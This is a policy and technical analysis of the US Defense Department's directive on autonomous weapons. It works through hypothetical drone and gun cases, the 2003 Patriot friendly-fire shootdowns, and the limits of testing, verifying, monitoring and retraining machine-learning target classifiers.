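The first hypothetical case is a new gun on a Navy destroyer that shoots down incoming missiles and has a supervised automatic mode like that of Phalanx. That mode makes it an autonomous weapon, so the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply. The gun still needs no senior review, because it has a supervisor, attacks only materiel and protects a crewed ship against fast attacks. Scharre writes that a weapon with an autonomous mode has to go through review, and mentions that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence systems have such modes, but this is true only if none of the other exemptions applies. The Navy would record its decision, test the gun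 under Section 3, complete a legal review and approve the gun through its usual channels.

The exemption depends partly on whether sailors can stop the gun in time, which the Navy could test. If trials showed that the gun could destroy a friendly helicopter before sailors reacted, the Navy would have trouble calling it operator-supervised. However, the directive does not require trial results to support an exemption.

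One example is a hypothetical Army loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. A machine-learning component classifies vehicles in the camera image, and the munition attacks any self-propelled gun it finds. The commander limits it to an area ten kilometres square and to 40 minutes. Just Security describes a similar weapon, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

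The answer to every question on the flowchart is no. The munition is not semi-autonomous, because a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group." Nobody supervises it, it is not used for defense, and its warhead is lethal. No earlier approval covers it, so it needs both reviews.

Before development, the Army would show the three officials how the munition stays within its area and what it does if it loses satellite navigation. It would also present a test plan with, for example, 200 flights over real guns and decoys and 100 over places with only civilian vehicles. The officials could ask for more winter flights. They could not learn much about the final model's errors, because the Army would not have trained it yet.

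Suppose the finished tests show the munition diving on a combine harvester in two of the 100 civilian flights. The Army has still met that part of the testing check, and the officials have to decide whether two in 100 is acceptable. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be as high as seven in 100, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A senior approval covers particular missions, settings and targets, so the officials could approve the munition for empty desert and refuse it for farmland.

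In the last case, the Army buys the same munition, but an operator watches the video and selects each gun before the munition attacks. The learned component only helps the munition track the selected gun. Just Security reports a similar arrangement in Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, when operators picked the targets on their screens and onboard software could adjust the flight path after the signal dropped out. If the munition is used only in this way, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. It still needs testing under Section 3, but the harvester result does not have to reach the three officials.

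The munition needs the review if the Army intends to use both modes, but it appears to remain exempt if the autonomous mode stays in the software and the Army does not intend to use it.

Test evidence from the supervised version would not easily carry over if the Army later decided to let the munition choose targets without an operator. In the supervised trials, the operator would ignore the harvester, and the record would show no wrong attack. Unless the testers had also logged which vehicles the software would have chosen by itself, the Army would know little about how the munition behaves alone. The change would require a senior review and probably new test flights.

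### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons rests on the assumption that they pose less risk of unintended engagements. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

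The directive did not exist in 2003, but Patriot would probably have qualified for the exemption. It had human supervisors and was defending designated areas against missiles. An aircraft counts as materiel even with people in it, so the rule against targeting people would not have protected the crews.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, investigated the incidents. Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles arrived during a month in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and a Patriot battery could be cut off from the wider picture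 of the air battle.

With so many aircraft and about 60 Patriot units, the Defense Science Board estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, the two shootdowns amount to one per million observations. Hawley instead counted the targets that US units fired on, and two of those 11 were friendly, or 18%. Both figures describe the same events, and a programme that could choose its own measure might well report the smaller one.

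The Army had some warning. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crew training did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

The problem partly persisted even after the deaths. When the Army tested new Patriot software after the war, similar friendly-fire errors were still far too common, yet the request to release the software mostly did not address the problems with crew performance and training. Hawley attributes part of this to the Army evaluator's limited authority. The evaluator could require a plan to repair faulty equipment but could not make the commands responsible for training fix it.

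The senior review before fielding covers training, doctrine and controls, and the officials who conduct it could insist on changes. Exempt weapons don't get this outside check, although the service must still certify that operators have the necessary training. No one can know whether such a review would have saved the three aircrew. The three reviewing officials might have received the same reassuring summary, and the Defense Science Board found that the incidents involved complex chains of failures, often with too little data to identify the exact causes.

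Defenders of the exemption can reply that weapons like Patriot and Phalanx have long service records and that delay in protecting troops also leads to deaths. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board recommended more operator control, not withdrawal. Exempt weapons are also still checked. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 text, it said that it requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before approving any weapon, and that the senior review is in addition to these.

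That is a good argument for exempting an old weapon in a familiar role. But the exemption depends on the weapon's use, not its record, so a new gun with a learned component could also qualify. Patriot had been in service for about two decades by 2003, and its record was falsely reassuring because the crowded sky over Iraq was so different from the attack its designers had prepared for. A weapon with senior approval needs a new review if its intended operating environment changes substantially. Exempt weapons have no such requirement, although Section 3 requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests. Ending the exemption after such a change would address the problem seen with Patriot without delaying every defensive gun.

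The strength of the ordinary route matters more for weapons that are exempt from senior review. The Pentagon is now shortening that route for counter-drone systems, many of which are likely to qualify for the defensive exemption. ExecutiveGov reports that the September 2026 memo bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created new risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such a system as a "risk of inaction."

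The first rule is sensible if "material change" includes a change of surroundings, because repeating an identical review wastes time. The paperwork for refusals is more worrying because it gives officials a reason to approve a system when the test evidence is thin, and neither account of the memo mentions an equivalent record of the risk of acting.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Under Paragraph 4.2, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need." Any one of four officials can request the waiver: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment. The waiver covers the requirements in Section 4, which contains both lists of checks, and Paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the weapon to have the approvals.

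Scharre notes that the 2012 text listed the officials who could request a waiver with an "and," while the 2023 text uses "or," so they no longer all need to agree. This could have a large effect, because an official who expects a colleague to refuse approval can now ask the deputy secretary for a waiver without the others. The directive does not define "urgent," set an expiry date for a waiver or require the officials to carry out the review later.

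The service must still complete the testing in Section 3 and obtain a legal review, because the waiver covers neither. But Section 3 does not require testing to be complete before fielding. In the directive, only the checks in Section 4 require test results by then, and a waiver removes those checks. Other acquisition rules may still impose a deadline.

Suppose war breaks out when the Army has completed 150 of 300 planned test flights of its loitering munition, all 150 in summer. With a waiver, and if no other rule prevented it, the Army could send the munition to the front and fly the winter tests afterwards. That might be the right choice if the alternative were to leave troops under artillery fire. The Army would still have to complete the other 150 flights, but soldiers might be using the munition in snow before it did.

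## What testing can show about a learned component

Suppose the Army's loitering munition completes all 300 test flights, in both winter and summer, without attacking a wrong target. The three reviewing officials must still judge how it will behave over a different country, against an enemy that has not yet encountered it. This is hard because the munition classifies vehicles with a learned component, which has no written rules for anyone to read.

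A familiar argument holds that testing cannot fully establish how the classifier will behave, because nobody can write a complete specification to verify it against or list every image its camera may produce. Tests can therefore put a limit on its likely failure rate only in conditions like the tested ones, and in war an enemy chooses many of the other conditions. If so, a munition can pass every test and still do something nobody predicted.

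These premises are more or less true, but the directive requires "sufficient confidence" rather than certainty. Whether testing can provide that confidence depends largely on how far engineers can weaken each premise.

### A specification nobody can finish

Programmers can specify the depot gun's size limits in one line, but they cannot specify "a self-propelled gun" that way, so the munition's developers train a neural network on labelled pictures. A neural network is a program that passes an image's brightness values through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the training algorithm changes until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Engineers can inspect every weight, but they cannot work out from the weights what the network will do with a gun under a tarpaulin.

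The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee at the US Air Force's request, found a "fundamental and persistent challenge" in knowing which requirements to test AI against. This is partly because a fielded system's behaviour is statistical and can change as the system takes in new data. The report's chapter on methods, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (DAF is the Department of the Air Force), concluded that the service's traditional process, which finishes developmental testing before operational testing begins, fails for AI. The committee still considered AI testable and held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to it just as they do to aircraft. These findings are three years old, and the Pentagon has issued new guidance since.

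In practice, the labelled pictures largely serve as the specification, and they can be wrong. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) re-examined a public collection of 33,771 images for training software to spot landmines lying on the ground. They found missing labels, misplaced outlines and, in one part of the collection, the names of the two mine types swapped. When they corrected only the swap and rescored the same outputs from five detectors, the average score rose from 10.1% to 35.0%. Anyone who trusted the original labels would have blamed the detectors for a labelling error, and such errors could also hide faults in a model.

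A specification can be useful without being complete. Armies have no complete specification for a soldier with binoculars, yet they can test how well he recognises vehicles. The Army can require that the munition never dive outside its ten-kilometre square or after its 40 minutes have run out. Programmers can write those limits as ordinary code that overrides the network, and engineers can verify that code without understanding the network. The limits control where and when the munition attacks, but they do much less to stop it from mistaking a combine harvester for a gun, because nobody can write a rule that separates the two in every picture.

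### Too many images to test

Test flights will never cover a noticeable share of the images a weapon's camera could produce. Even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than such a camera would normally produce, contains 8,112 brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits.

Testing can be informative even though it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Almost all of those images are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record. Testers can estimate how the component will perform on the rest from a sample, much as pollsters estimate how a country will vote, as long as the sample resembles the images the component will encounter.

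Engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. Suppose they want to prove that the munition's network will still recognise a gun if the pixels get slightly brighter or darker. They take one picture and define a set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than two levels out of 255. Then they calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take for any image in the set. If the lowest possible score for "gun" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no image in the set can change the answer. Often the ranges are too wide to decide the question. The engineers then split the problem into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation for each, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

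### How far formal verification reaches

Verification tools have become good at solving the problems researchers choose for them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182. But the competing teams vote on which problems go into that track, so the result doesn't show how often a tool would succeed on a weapon's learned component.

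Many of the problems are also small. One group uses networks with five inputs and 300 neurons (the units in the layers) to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The object-detection problem uses a cut-down detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another set lets an indoor robot's camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone's camera moves between two frames. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million weights, but only 18 problems used it.

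A verification tool can usually prove a network's answer stable for fewer inputs than the network classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues list results on a standard collection of small photographs for networks trained specifically to withstand small changes and to be easier to verify. When each pixel could change by up to eight levels out of 255, one network classified 57.19% of the pictures correctly, but the tool could prove the correct answer stable for only 35.49%. With a limit of two levels, a network of the same design classified 83.54% correctly, and the tool could prove the correct answer stable for 66.04%. For a wider network, the tool had not reached a result after 1,000 seconds in 14.33% of cases.

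A proof of this kind covers only small changes to pixels, so it does not cover snow or a new viewing angle. Kaulen and colleagues describe one benchmark that tries to address such a shift by attaching a second network that produces distorted images. The benchmark covers handwritten digits that lean to one side, and the proof applies only to distortions the second network can produce. An equivalent proof for snow would need a model of snow that engineers trusted.

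Another problem is that a weapon's small onboard computer may store the network's weights with fewer digits than the developers' machines, which makes the deployed network slightly different from the one they trained. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can verify networks despite such rounding. In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, allowing for the rounding error of 8-bit storage in one layer, the software proved the answer safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. The other 31 answers may also be safe, but the software could not prove it. For large networks, where exact analysis can become intractable, the software estimates the range of outputs by sampling inputs, so the estimate again depends on whether the samples resemble real use.

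Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Engineers might now be able to prove useful properties of a small network that steers a munition or keeps it from hitting others nearby, but they cannot yet prove that a full-sized vision system will never misclassify a harvester as a gun, so they still depend on trials for that.

### What 300 clean flights prove

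The calculation that gave 598 clean shots for the depot gun also works in reverse. After *n* flights without a failure, testers can ask what failure rate *p* would have made such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or about 1% after 300 clean flights. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 flights are too few to establish that.

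The Army would need about 30,000 clean flights to lower the bound to one in 10,000. At ten flights a day, that would take more than eight years.

The flights must be independent, like the depot gun's shots. If the Army flies 300 times over the same six vehicles during two sunny weeks, it learns much less than it would from 300 independent flights. Likewise, a camera that films one gun for a minute at 30 frames a second records 1,800 images, but together they are closer to a single trial than to 1,800 trials.

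Even a perfectly run test applies only to the kinds of scene that it included. Suppose the munition fails in 1% of scenes of the kinds tested. Another 2% of the scenes it will meet in war are of a kind that nobody tested, perhaps farmyards after snowfall, and there it fails 30% of the time. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0098 + 0.0060 = 0.0158

or about 1.6%, more than half as high again as in the tested scenes. More flights over familiar scenes would hardly help. If the failure rate there were only one in 10,000, the overall rate would still be about 0.6%, roughly 60 times as high as the tests indicated.

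Testers can address this by choosing scenes at random from the places where the Army will use the munition, instead of from a convenient range. Three hundred such flights would include about six snowy farmyards, and the chance of seeing at least one failure there would be about 84%. This works very well for a depot gun that will stay in one place, since testers can go there in winter. It is harder to do for a munition meant for a future war in an unknown country.

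### Detectors outside their training conditions

The 30% in that calculation is invented, but accuracy often drops sharply when conditions differ from those in a detector's training data. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors from nine families on images of dummy landmines in Italy, then tested them on new images from Italy and the United States. They used a standard score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more mines and falls when it raises more false alarms. All 35 scored lower on the American images. The table gives three examples, with the Italian score first.

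| Detector | Score | Mines found | Detections that were correct | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908, 0.470 | 84.7%, 39.7% | 91.8%, 45.9% | 401 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779, 0.449 | 76.4%, 36.1% | 91.1%, 97.8% | 109 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880, 0.799 | 80.5%, 67.5% | 93.2%, 88.3% | 22 |

YOLOv12-Small had the best score in Italy, so a programme that tested only there would probably have chosen it. In the United States, more than half of its detections were wrong because there was no mine, the outline was in the wrong place or it confused the two types. D-FINE-XLarge missed nearly two thirds of the American mines but raised hardly any false alarms. A munition whose detector misses the target may run out of fuel and achieve nothing, while one whose detector reports a gun where there is none may kill a farmer. Officials who saw only the overall scores, 0.470 and 0.449,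 would think the two detectors were about equally good.

RF-DETR-Large lost much less, so a severe drop is not inevitable. But it was also the slowest of the 35 on the same powerful processor, which matters for a small drone with a small computer. The experiment cannot show which difference caused the drop, because the American images also varied in slope, camera angle, distance and how much of each mine was visible. Landmine detectors are not weapons, but their task resembles the munition's because both have to pick out a small object from a cluttered background.

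*ContextShift* (2026) tested five modern object detectors on COCO-O, which shows everyday objects in unusual forms such as tattoos. All five lost about half of their score, so this test alone would have made them look equally robust. In a more controlled test that changed the objects' surroundings, the number of missed objects per image rose by 23.5% for the best detector and 71.8% for the worst. The detectors mostly failed by making fewer detections.

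The best-known military case comes from a speech by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. He described an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well in ideal conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, developers had trained it to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and testers then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program estimated its accuracy at 90%, while the real figure was about 25%. The accounts differ on whether the missiles were surface-to-surface or surface-to-air, and neither gives the number of trials, so the 25% figure deserves some caution. The case also partly supports testing, because a test exposed the problem before anyone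 used the program in combat.

### When the enemy picks the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, will try to make a weapon fail. Suppose the enemy discovers that snow-coloured netting produces the same 30% failure rate as the snowy farmyards, and hangs it until 60% of all scenes contain some. The overall failure rate becomes 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 18.4%, even though the munition and its test record have not changed. Random sampling would not have helped much, because the enemy put up the netting after the tests.

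An enemy may also attack the network itself with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed by computer to make a detector fail. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches on several detectors, including some built on vision-language models, then repeated the attack on a set of driving scenes that the patches were not designed for. The patches became more effective against some models and less effective against others, so the new scenes were not uniformly harder.

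Three of the models changed in how they failed. One model's rate of missing the object altogether fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, but its overall failure rate fell much less. More of its remaining failures came from putting the object in the wrong place or mislabelling it, and a system that relies on the detector's output cannot spot those errors. Three conventional detectors still failed mainly by missing the object. The difference is serious for a munition, which can break off the attack if its software finds no gun but will carry on if the software reports one in the wrong place.

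This part of the argument has good replies. The enemy has limited time and money, and often doesn't know which network the munition uses. Netting and decoys have always fooled people too. Engineers can add a second sensor, such as radar, so a printed pattern alone is not enough. Testers can have an opposing team attack the munition over several rounds, which the directive's wording on adaptive adversaries already seems to require. All of this makes simple tricks less likely to work, but the enemy can keep experimenting after the test ends, for as long as the war lasts.

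People who use such weapons seem to take the limitation for granted. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged." He gave no failure rates, and his remark is as much about where a commander chooses to use the weapon as about its software.

### The engineers' case

An engineer can accept the whole argument and still consider the risk manageable. Designers of aircraft and bridges cannot list every condition their designs will face either. They restrict use, add safety margins and monitor for problems, and similar methods exist for learned components.

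The simplest method is to restrict where the weapon operates. If the Army forbids its munition to fly over farmland and the share of untested scenes falls from 2% to 0.2%, the failure rate in the earlier example drops from about 1.6% to 1.06%. Restrictions can also help people catch mistakes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Luke Cropsey said that with narrow uses, operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. They can only do this if they see the result in time, so for a munition beyond radio contact, the restriction must reduce failures without their help.

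In simulation, a computer can run 30,000 flights in a few nights and show the munition harvesters in many kinds of light and from many angles. The committee's chapter describes how makers of self-driving cars use simulated scenes to prepare for rare cases, both those they foresaw and those their cars have met on the road. Cars on the road send back a steady supply of new cases. An Air Force unit at war may not have the bandwidth for that, and a munition that destroys itself on impact has little chance to send back data afterwards. The Army's simulation would therefore depend more on what its designers foresaw. It also has to match reality, which testers could check by simulating each of the 300 real flights and comparing the results. If the real munition sometimes mistakes a harvester for a gun and the simulated one never does, the 30,000 simulated flights are weak evidence of how the real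 munition will behave.

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include an official from the operational test director's office, consider many methods from AI research inadequate for testing in defence programmes, because one organisation develops the AI and another tests it. For instance, a government tester without the training pictures would find it hard to say which scenes are unfamiliar to the network.

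A run-time monitor is software that tracks a learned component during operation and raises an alarm when its outputs may be unreliable. Some monitors check the incoming image for blur, fog or anything unlike the training pictures. Others measure the network's uncertainty, for example by processing the same image several times with randomly chosen layers switched off and comparing the outputs. If the outputs vary widely, the image is probably difficult for the network. The munition could break off its attack in response to an alarm, so a monitor is one way to provide the fallback that the directive requires.

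Suppose the munition's monitor catches 80% of the unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the familiar ones. On the earlier figures, the munition would break off 6.5% of its attacks, and the failure rate among those it completes would fall from about 1.6% to 1.1%. Most commanders would probably accept that trade. The depot gun is a harder case, because if its monitor stops it during a raid, the fuel it is defending will burn.

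It is uncertain whether monitors perform that well. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests on COCO-O, the collection with the tattoo images. On those images, the scores of two detectors fell by about 76% and 69%. Two of the detectors in the study showed only slightly more uncertainty even when their performance collapsed. Because their uncertainty did rise, better calibration might make the signal usable. The Air Force's target-recognition program had a similar fault, since a monitor relying on its estimate of 90% would have raised no alarm.

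Checking the image instead can mislead, because two kinds of bad weather can look much the same to a person but affect a detector quite differently. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out this problem and proposes a method that estimates how a particular detector is responding to current conditions, without newly labeled images. That is closer to what a commander wants to know, although the estimate can also be wrong. A monitor is also software that needs testing, and its worst errors are likely to come in scenes its developers did not foresee.

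Finally, the engineers argue that it makes little sense to reject a munition because it sometimes errs, since nobody expects soldiers to be perfect either. If tired gunners with seconds to decide pick the wrong target three times in 100, a munition that does so 1.6 times in 100 would spare lives, even with its weakness in snowy farmyards. This argument is strong where someone has measured both error rates in the same scenes. A fair test would include the farmyards for the gunners too, and give them the sensors and time they would really have.

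Munitions and human gunners can have the same average error rate over a year, but the munitions' errors can occur together because every munition of the same model carries the same network. If the Army launched 1,000 of them over snowy farmland, with a failure rate of 30%, it could expect about 300 wrong attacks, perhaps within an hour. A thousand gunners would also make mistakes, but not all for the same reason, and the first to notice a problem could warn the others. Commanders could limit the damage by launching a few munitions first and checking what they hit.

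### What tests catch before fielding

Pre-fielding tests are good at finding some kinds of unpredictable behaviour and nearly useless against others.

| Behaviour | Do tests catch it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors in planned conditions | Yes | A few hundred independent trials |
| Rare errors in planned conditions | Seldom | Tens of thousands of trials, mostly simulated |
| Errors in a foreseeable new setting, such as snow or a steeper camera angle | Yes, if the plan includes it | Trials in that setting, with separate results |
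| Errors in a setting nobody foresaw | Only by luck | Scenes chosen at random from places of real use |
| Answers that flip after tiny changes to pixels | Often, in small networks | Formal verification |
| High confidence in wrong answers | Yes, in any tested setting | Records that compare confidence with results |
| Failures caused by known decoys and patches | Usually | An opposing team with time and access |
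| Failures caused by tricks the enemy invents later | No | Observation in use |

Several of these depend on the test plan rather than the technology. A change of camera angle is easy to foresee and cheap to test, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. At the first review, the three officials can add testing in winter or in a second country to the plan. At the second, they could ask for a list of untested conditions.

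Testers can find rare errors with enough money and time, and simulation is making this cheaper. But even an unlimited test budget would not reveal an enemy trick that nobody has thought of yet. The first evidence of such a trick will come from a munition already in use, if someone is recording what it attacks.

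## Retraining, monitoring and reprogramming after fielding

Because tests before fielding will miss some behaviour, the 2023 directive also requires the military to monitor its weapons in use, correct faults and test the corrections. For example, a drone crew might film the Army's loitering munition diving at a combine harvester in the snow. Engineers would then collect pictures of snowy farmyards, retrain the classifier, test it and load it onto the munitions still in storage. The directive has clauses on most of these steps, but some are much more binding than others.

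### Noticing the fault

After initial operational testing, programmes must collect data on the weapon as instructed by the operational test director, who also sets standards for data collection and monitoring once the weapon is in the field. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require further testing.

For weapons that go through the senior review, the three officials must also verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place to cover changes in "data inputs, and use" as well as in the environment. If the crew of a depot gun exempt from that review started firing it at larger drones, only its use would have changed, and Section 3 does not clearly require anyone to monitor for that.

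*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI and autonomy, adds some detail. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan, and testers must make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives. The programme manager must also decide which kinds of change will require new operational tests. For example, new tests might be required if more than 5% of a week's images look unlike the training images. Setting the criteria early makes it harder to explain away drift later. However, the programme manager, who has a schedule and a budget to protect, could set them too loosely.

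The depot gun is easy to monitor because it can store every image and every shot, but the munition destroys its own records. Suppose only one in ten sends back a usable last picture. The Army would learn of a new fault, on average, at about the tenth wrong attack. If 5% of attacks went wrong, that would take about 200 launches. The pictures would also come mostly from places without jamming, where the enemy may be using fewer decoys, so the record would probably understate how often attacks go wrong. A second drone filming the strikes would help if it could reach the area.

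### Proving that engineers can reprogram it

Section 3 requires tests of every weapon with AI to confirm that its "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." The requirement is stricter for weapons in the senior review. Tests must already have shown that engineers can reprogram them fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that emerge in later use. The 2012 text contained neither requirement.

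Nobody can show in advance how long it will take to correct an unknown fault, but testers can rehearse a correction and time it. For example, an opposing team could hide vehicles under netting that the developers have never seen. Suppose the programme's staff need two days to notice the failures, three to collect and label pictures, one to retrain the network, four to test it and five to install the new software on crated munitions near the front. The correction would then take 15 days.

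A programme could time only the retraining and claim to have met Section 3. For the senior review, officials should ask for the full 15-day figure, because the correction has no effect until it is installed on the munitions. The directive doesn't define "rapidly" or "timely" in days.

### Operating states and the state transition matrix

After a change to the system, retesting must identify any new "operating states," which the glossary defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move between operating states.

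Suppose the munition has four states: searching for vehicles, tracking one, diving to engage it, and aborting. Its matrix has a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state, which makes 16 cells.

| From | To search | To track | To engage | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | Yes |

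The munition must not dive on anything it has not first tracked, so the table entry for moving directly from search to engage is "no." Testers can try to break that rule, for instance by suddenly showing the munition a gun at close range while it is searching. They can also check that the munition never resumes an attack it has aborted.

Suppose engineers add a fifth state, hold, in which the munition circles and waits for an operator. The matrix grows to 25 cells, and the nine new ones are four ways into hold, four ways out and one for staying there. If the engineers allow the munition to go from abort to hold and from hold to search, it can resume an attack after aborting, even though none of the original 16 cells has changed. Testers who examined each new cell separately could overlook this, which is a good reason to test the whole weapon again.

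Under the 2023 text, such a change "may require" a new operational test of the whole system if the operational test director so directs. Tests of each new or revised state now also depend on the director's direction, whereas the Department of Defense's 2012 text required them regardless.

Retraining can change the munition's behaviour without changing the matrix. Suppose the munition moves from track to engage when its classifier scores a vehicle above 0.90 as a gun in ten images in a row. The old network scores a certain harvester at 0.84, so the munition goes back to searching, but the retrained network scores the same harvester at 0.93, so the munition engages it. The matrix allowed the move from track to engage both before and after retraining, so a tester who compared the two versions would find no difference.

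Counting how often the munition goes from track to engage in each kind of scene would be more useful than a matrix of its states. If it did so for two harvesters in 100 before retraining and seven in 100 afterwards, the problem would be obvious. Including the classifier's score in the "vector" would enlarge the matrix without showing which score a harvester gets. With scores from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, the munition would have 404 states and its matrix 163,216 cells.

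The 2023 wording improves on the 2012 text, which required testers to look for new states and changes in the state transition matrix. Testers must now look for new states and "other relevant changes," which can include a change in when the munition dives. But the purpose of retesting is still to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded," and the glossary does not define those features. The munition's geographic limit is surely one. Its ability to avoid attacking harvesters ought to be another, since little else protects the farmer once the munition is over his field, but a programme could classify that as performance rather than safety.

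### Why old test results lose value

Training can adjust all of a network's weights, so adding pictures of snowy farmyards to the training data may change the network's outputs in scenes without snow. The 300 clean test flights tested the old network, not the retrained one. According to the Department of Defense's manual, even repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

The following invented figures show how an update can improve a network's average performance but make it worse in some cases. Testers run the old and new networks on 10,000 recorded scenes.

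| Scenes | Number | Old errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy farmyards | 200 | 60 | 10 |
| Stubble fields after harvest | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| Everything else | 9,300 | 93 | 93 |
| Total | 10,000 | 158 | 143 |

Retraining has lowered the overall error rate from 1.58% to 1.43% and largely fixed the snow problem, but it has raised the error rate in stubble fields from 1% to 8%. If the Army used the munition in late summer and half of its scenes were stubble fields, the new network would fail 4.5% of the time and the old one 1%. The row with 93 errors for both networks may also include new faults, because the two may have failed in different scenes. Testers therefore need to compare the networks scene by scene and list every scene that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong.

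The manual requires test plans to state how often developers train the models and which regression tests follow, and to track versions of the models and data. Testers must also keep an independent set of test scenes that the developers never see. Repeated updates can make this set less independent. If testers reject an update and explain that it failed on stubble fields, the developers will add stubble fields to the training data, and after ten such rounds they will know a lot about the hidden scenes. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps if the new scenes come from recent fighting.

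Earlier tests of the warhead are still good evidence after the network is retrained, as are tests of the code for the geographic limit if that code is separate from the network. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes "code isolation," the separation of critical from noncritical software, among its methods. Testers would still have to check that a larger network doesn't slow down the computer if it also runs the code for the limit.

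Good records make all these comparisons easier. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a new instruction on the department's software, in effect since 8 September. The instruction requires continuous monitoring of AI performance benchmarks in operation, and a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Under that rule, a careful reviewer would catch a faulty patch to the munition's abort logic written by an AI coding tool. It is less clear that the rule covers a retrained classifier, because retraining changes the weights and may produce no new code to read.

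A weapon that kept learning during a mission would leave no time for any of these tests. The directive does not expressly ban such a weapon, but fielding one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to test "any further changes to the system." According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 countries had endorsed, calls for such systems to be subject to processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Monitoring detects degradation only after it has occurred.

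### When an update needs a new senior review

A modified version of an approved weapon must pass both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved."

Horowitz imagines a later model of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside a piloted plane. A human pilot oversees the first model's use of force, but updated software lets the later model attack enemy bombers by itself. If the first model was semi-autonomous, this change clearly requires a senior review, while correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen does not.

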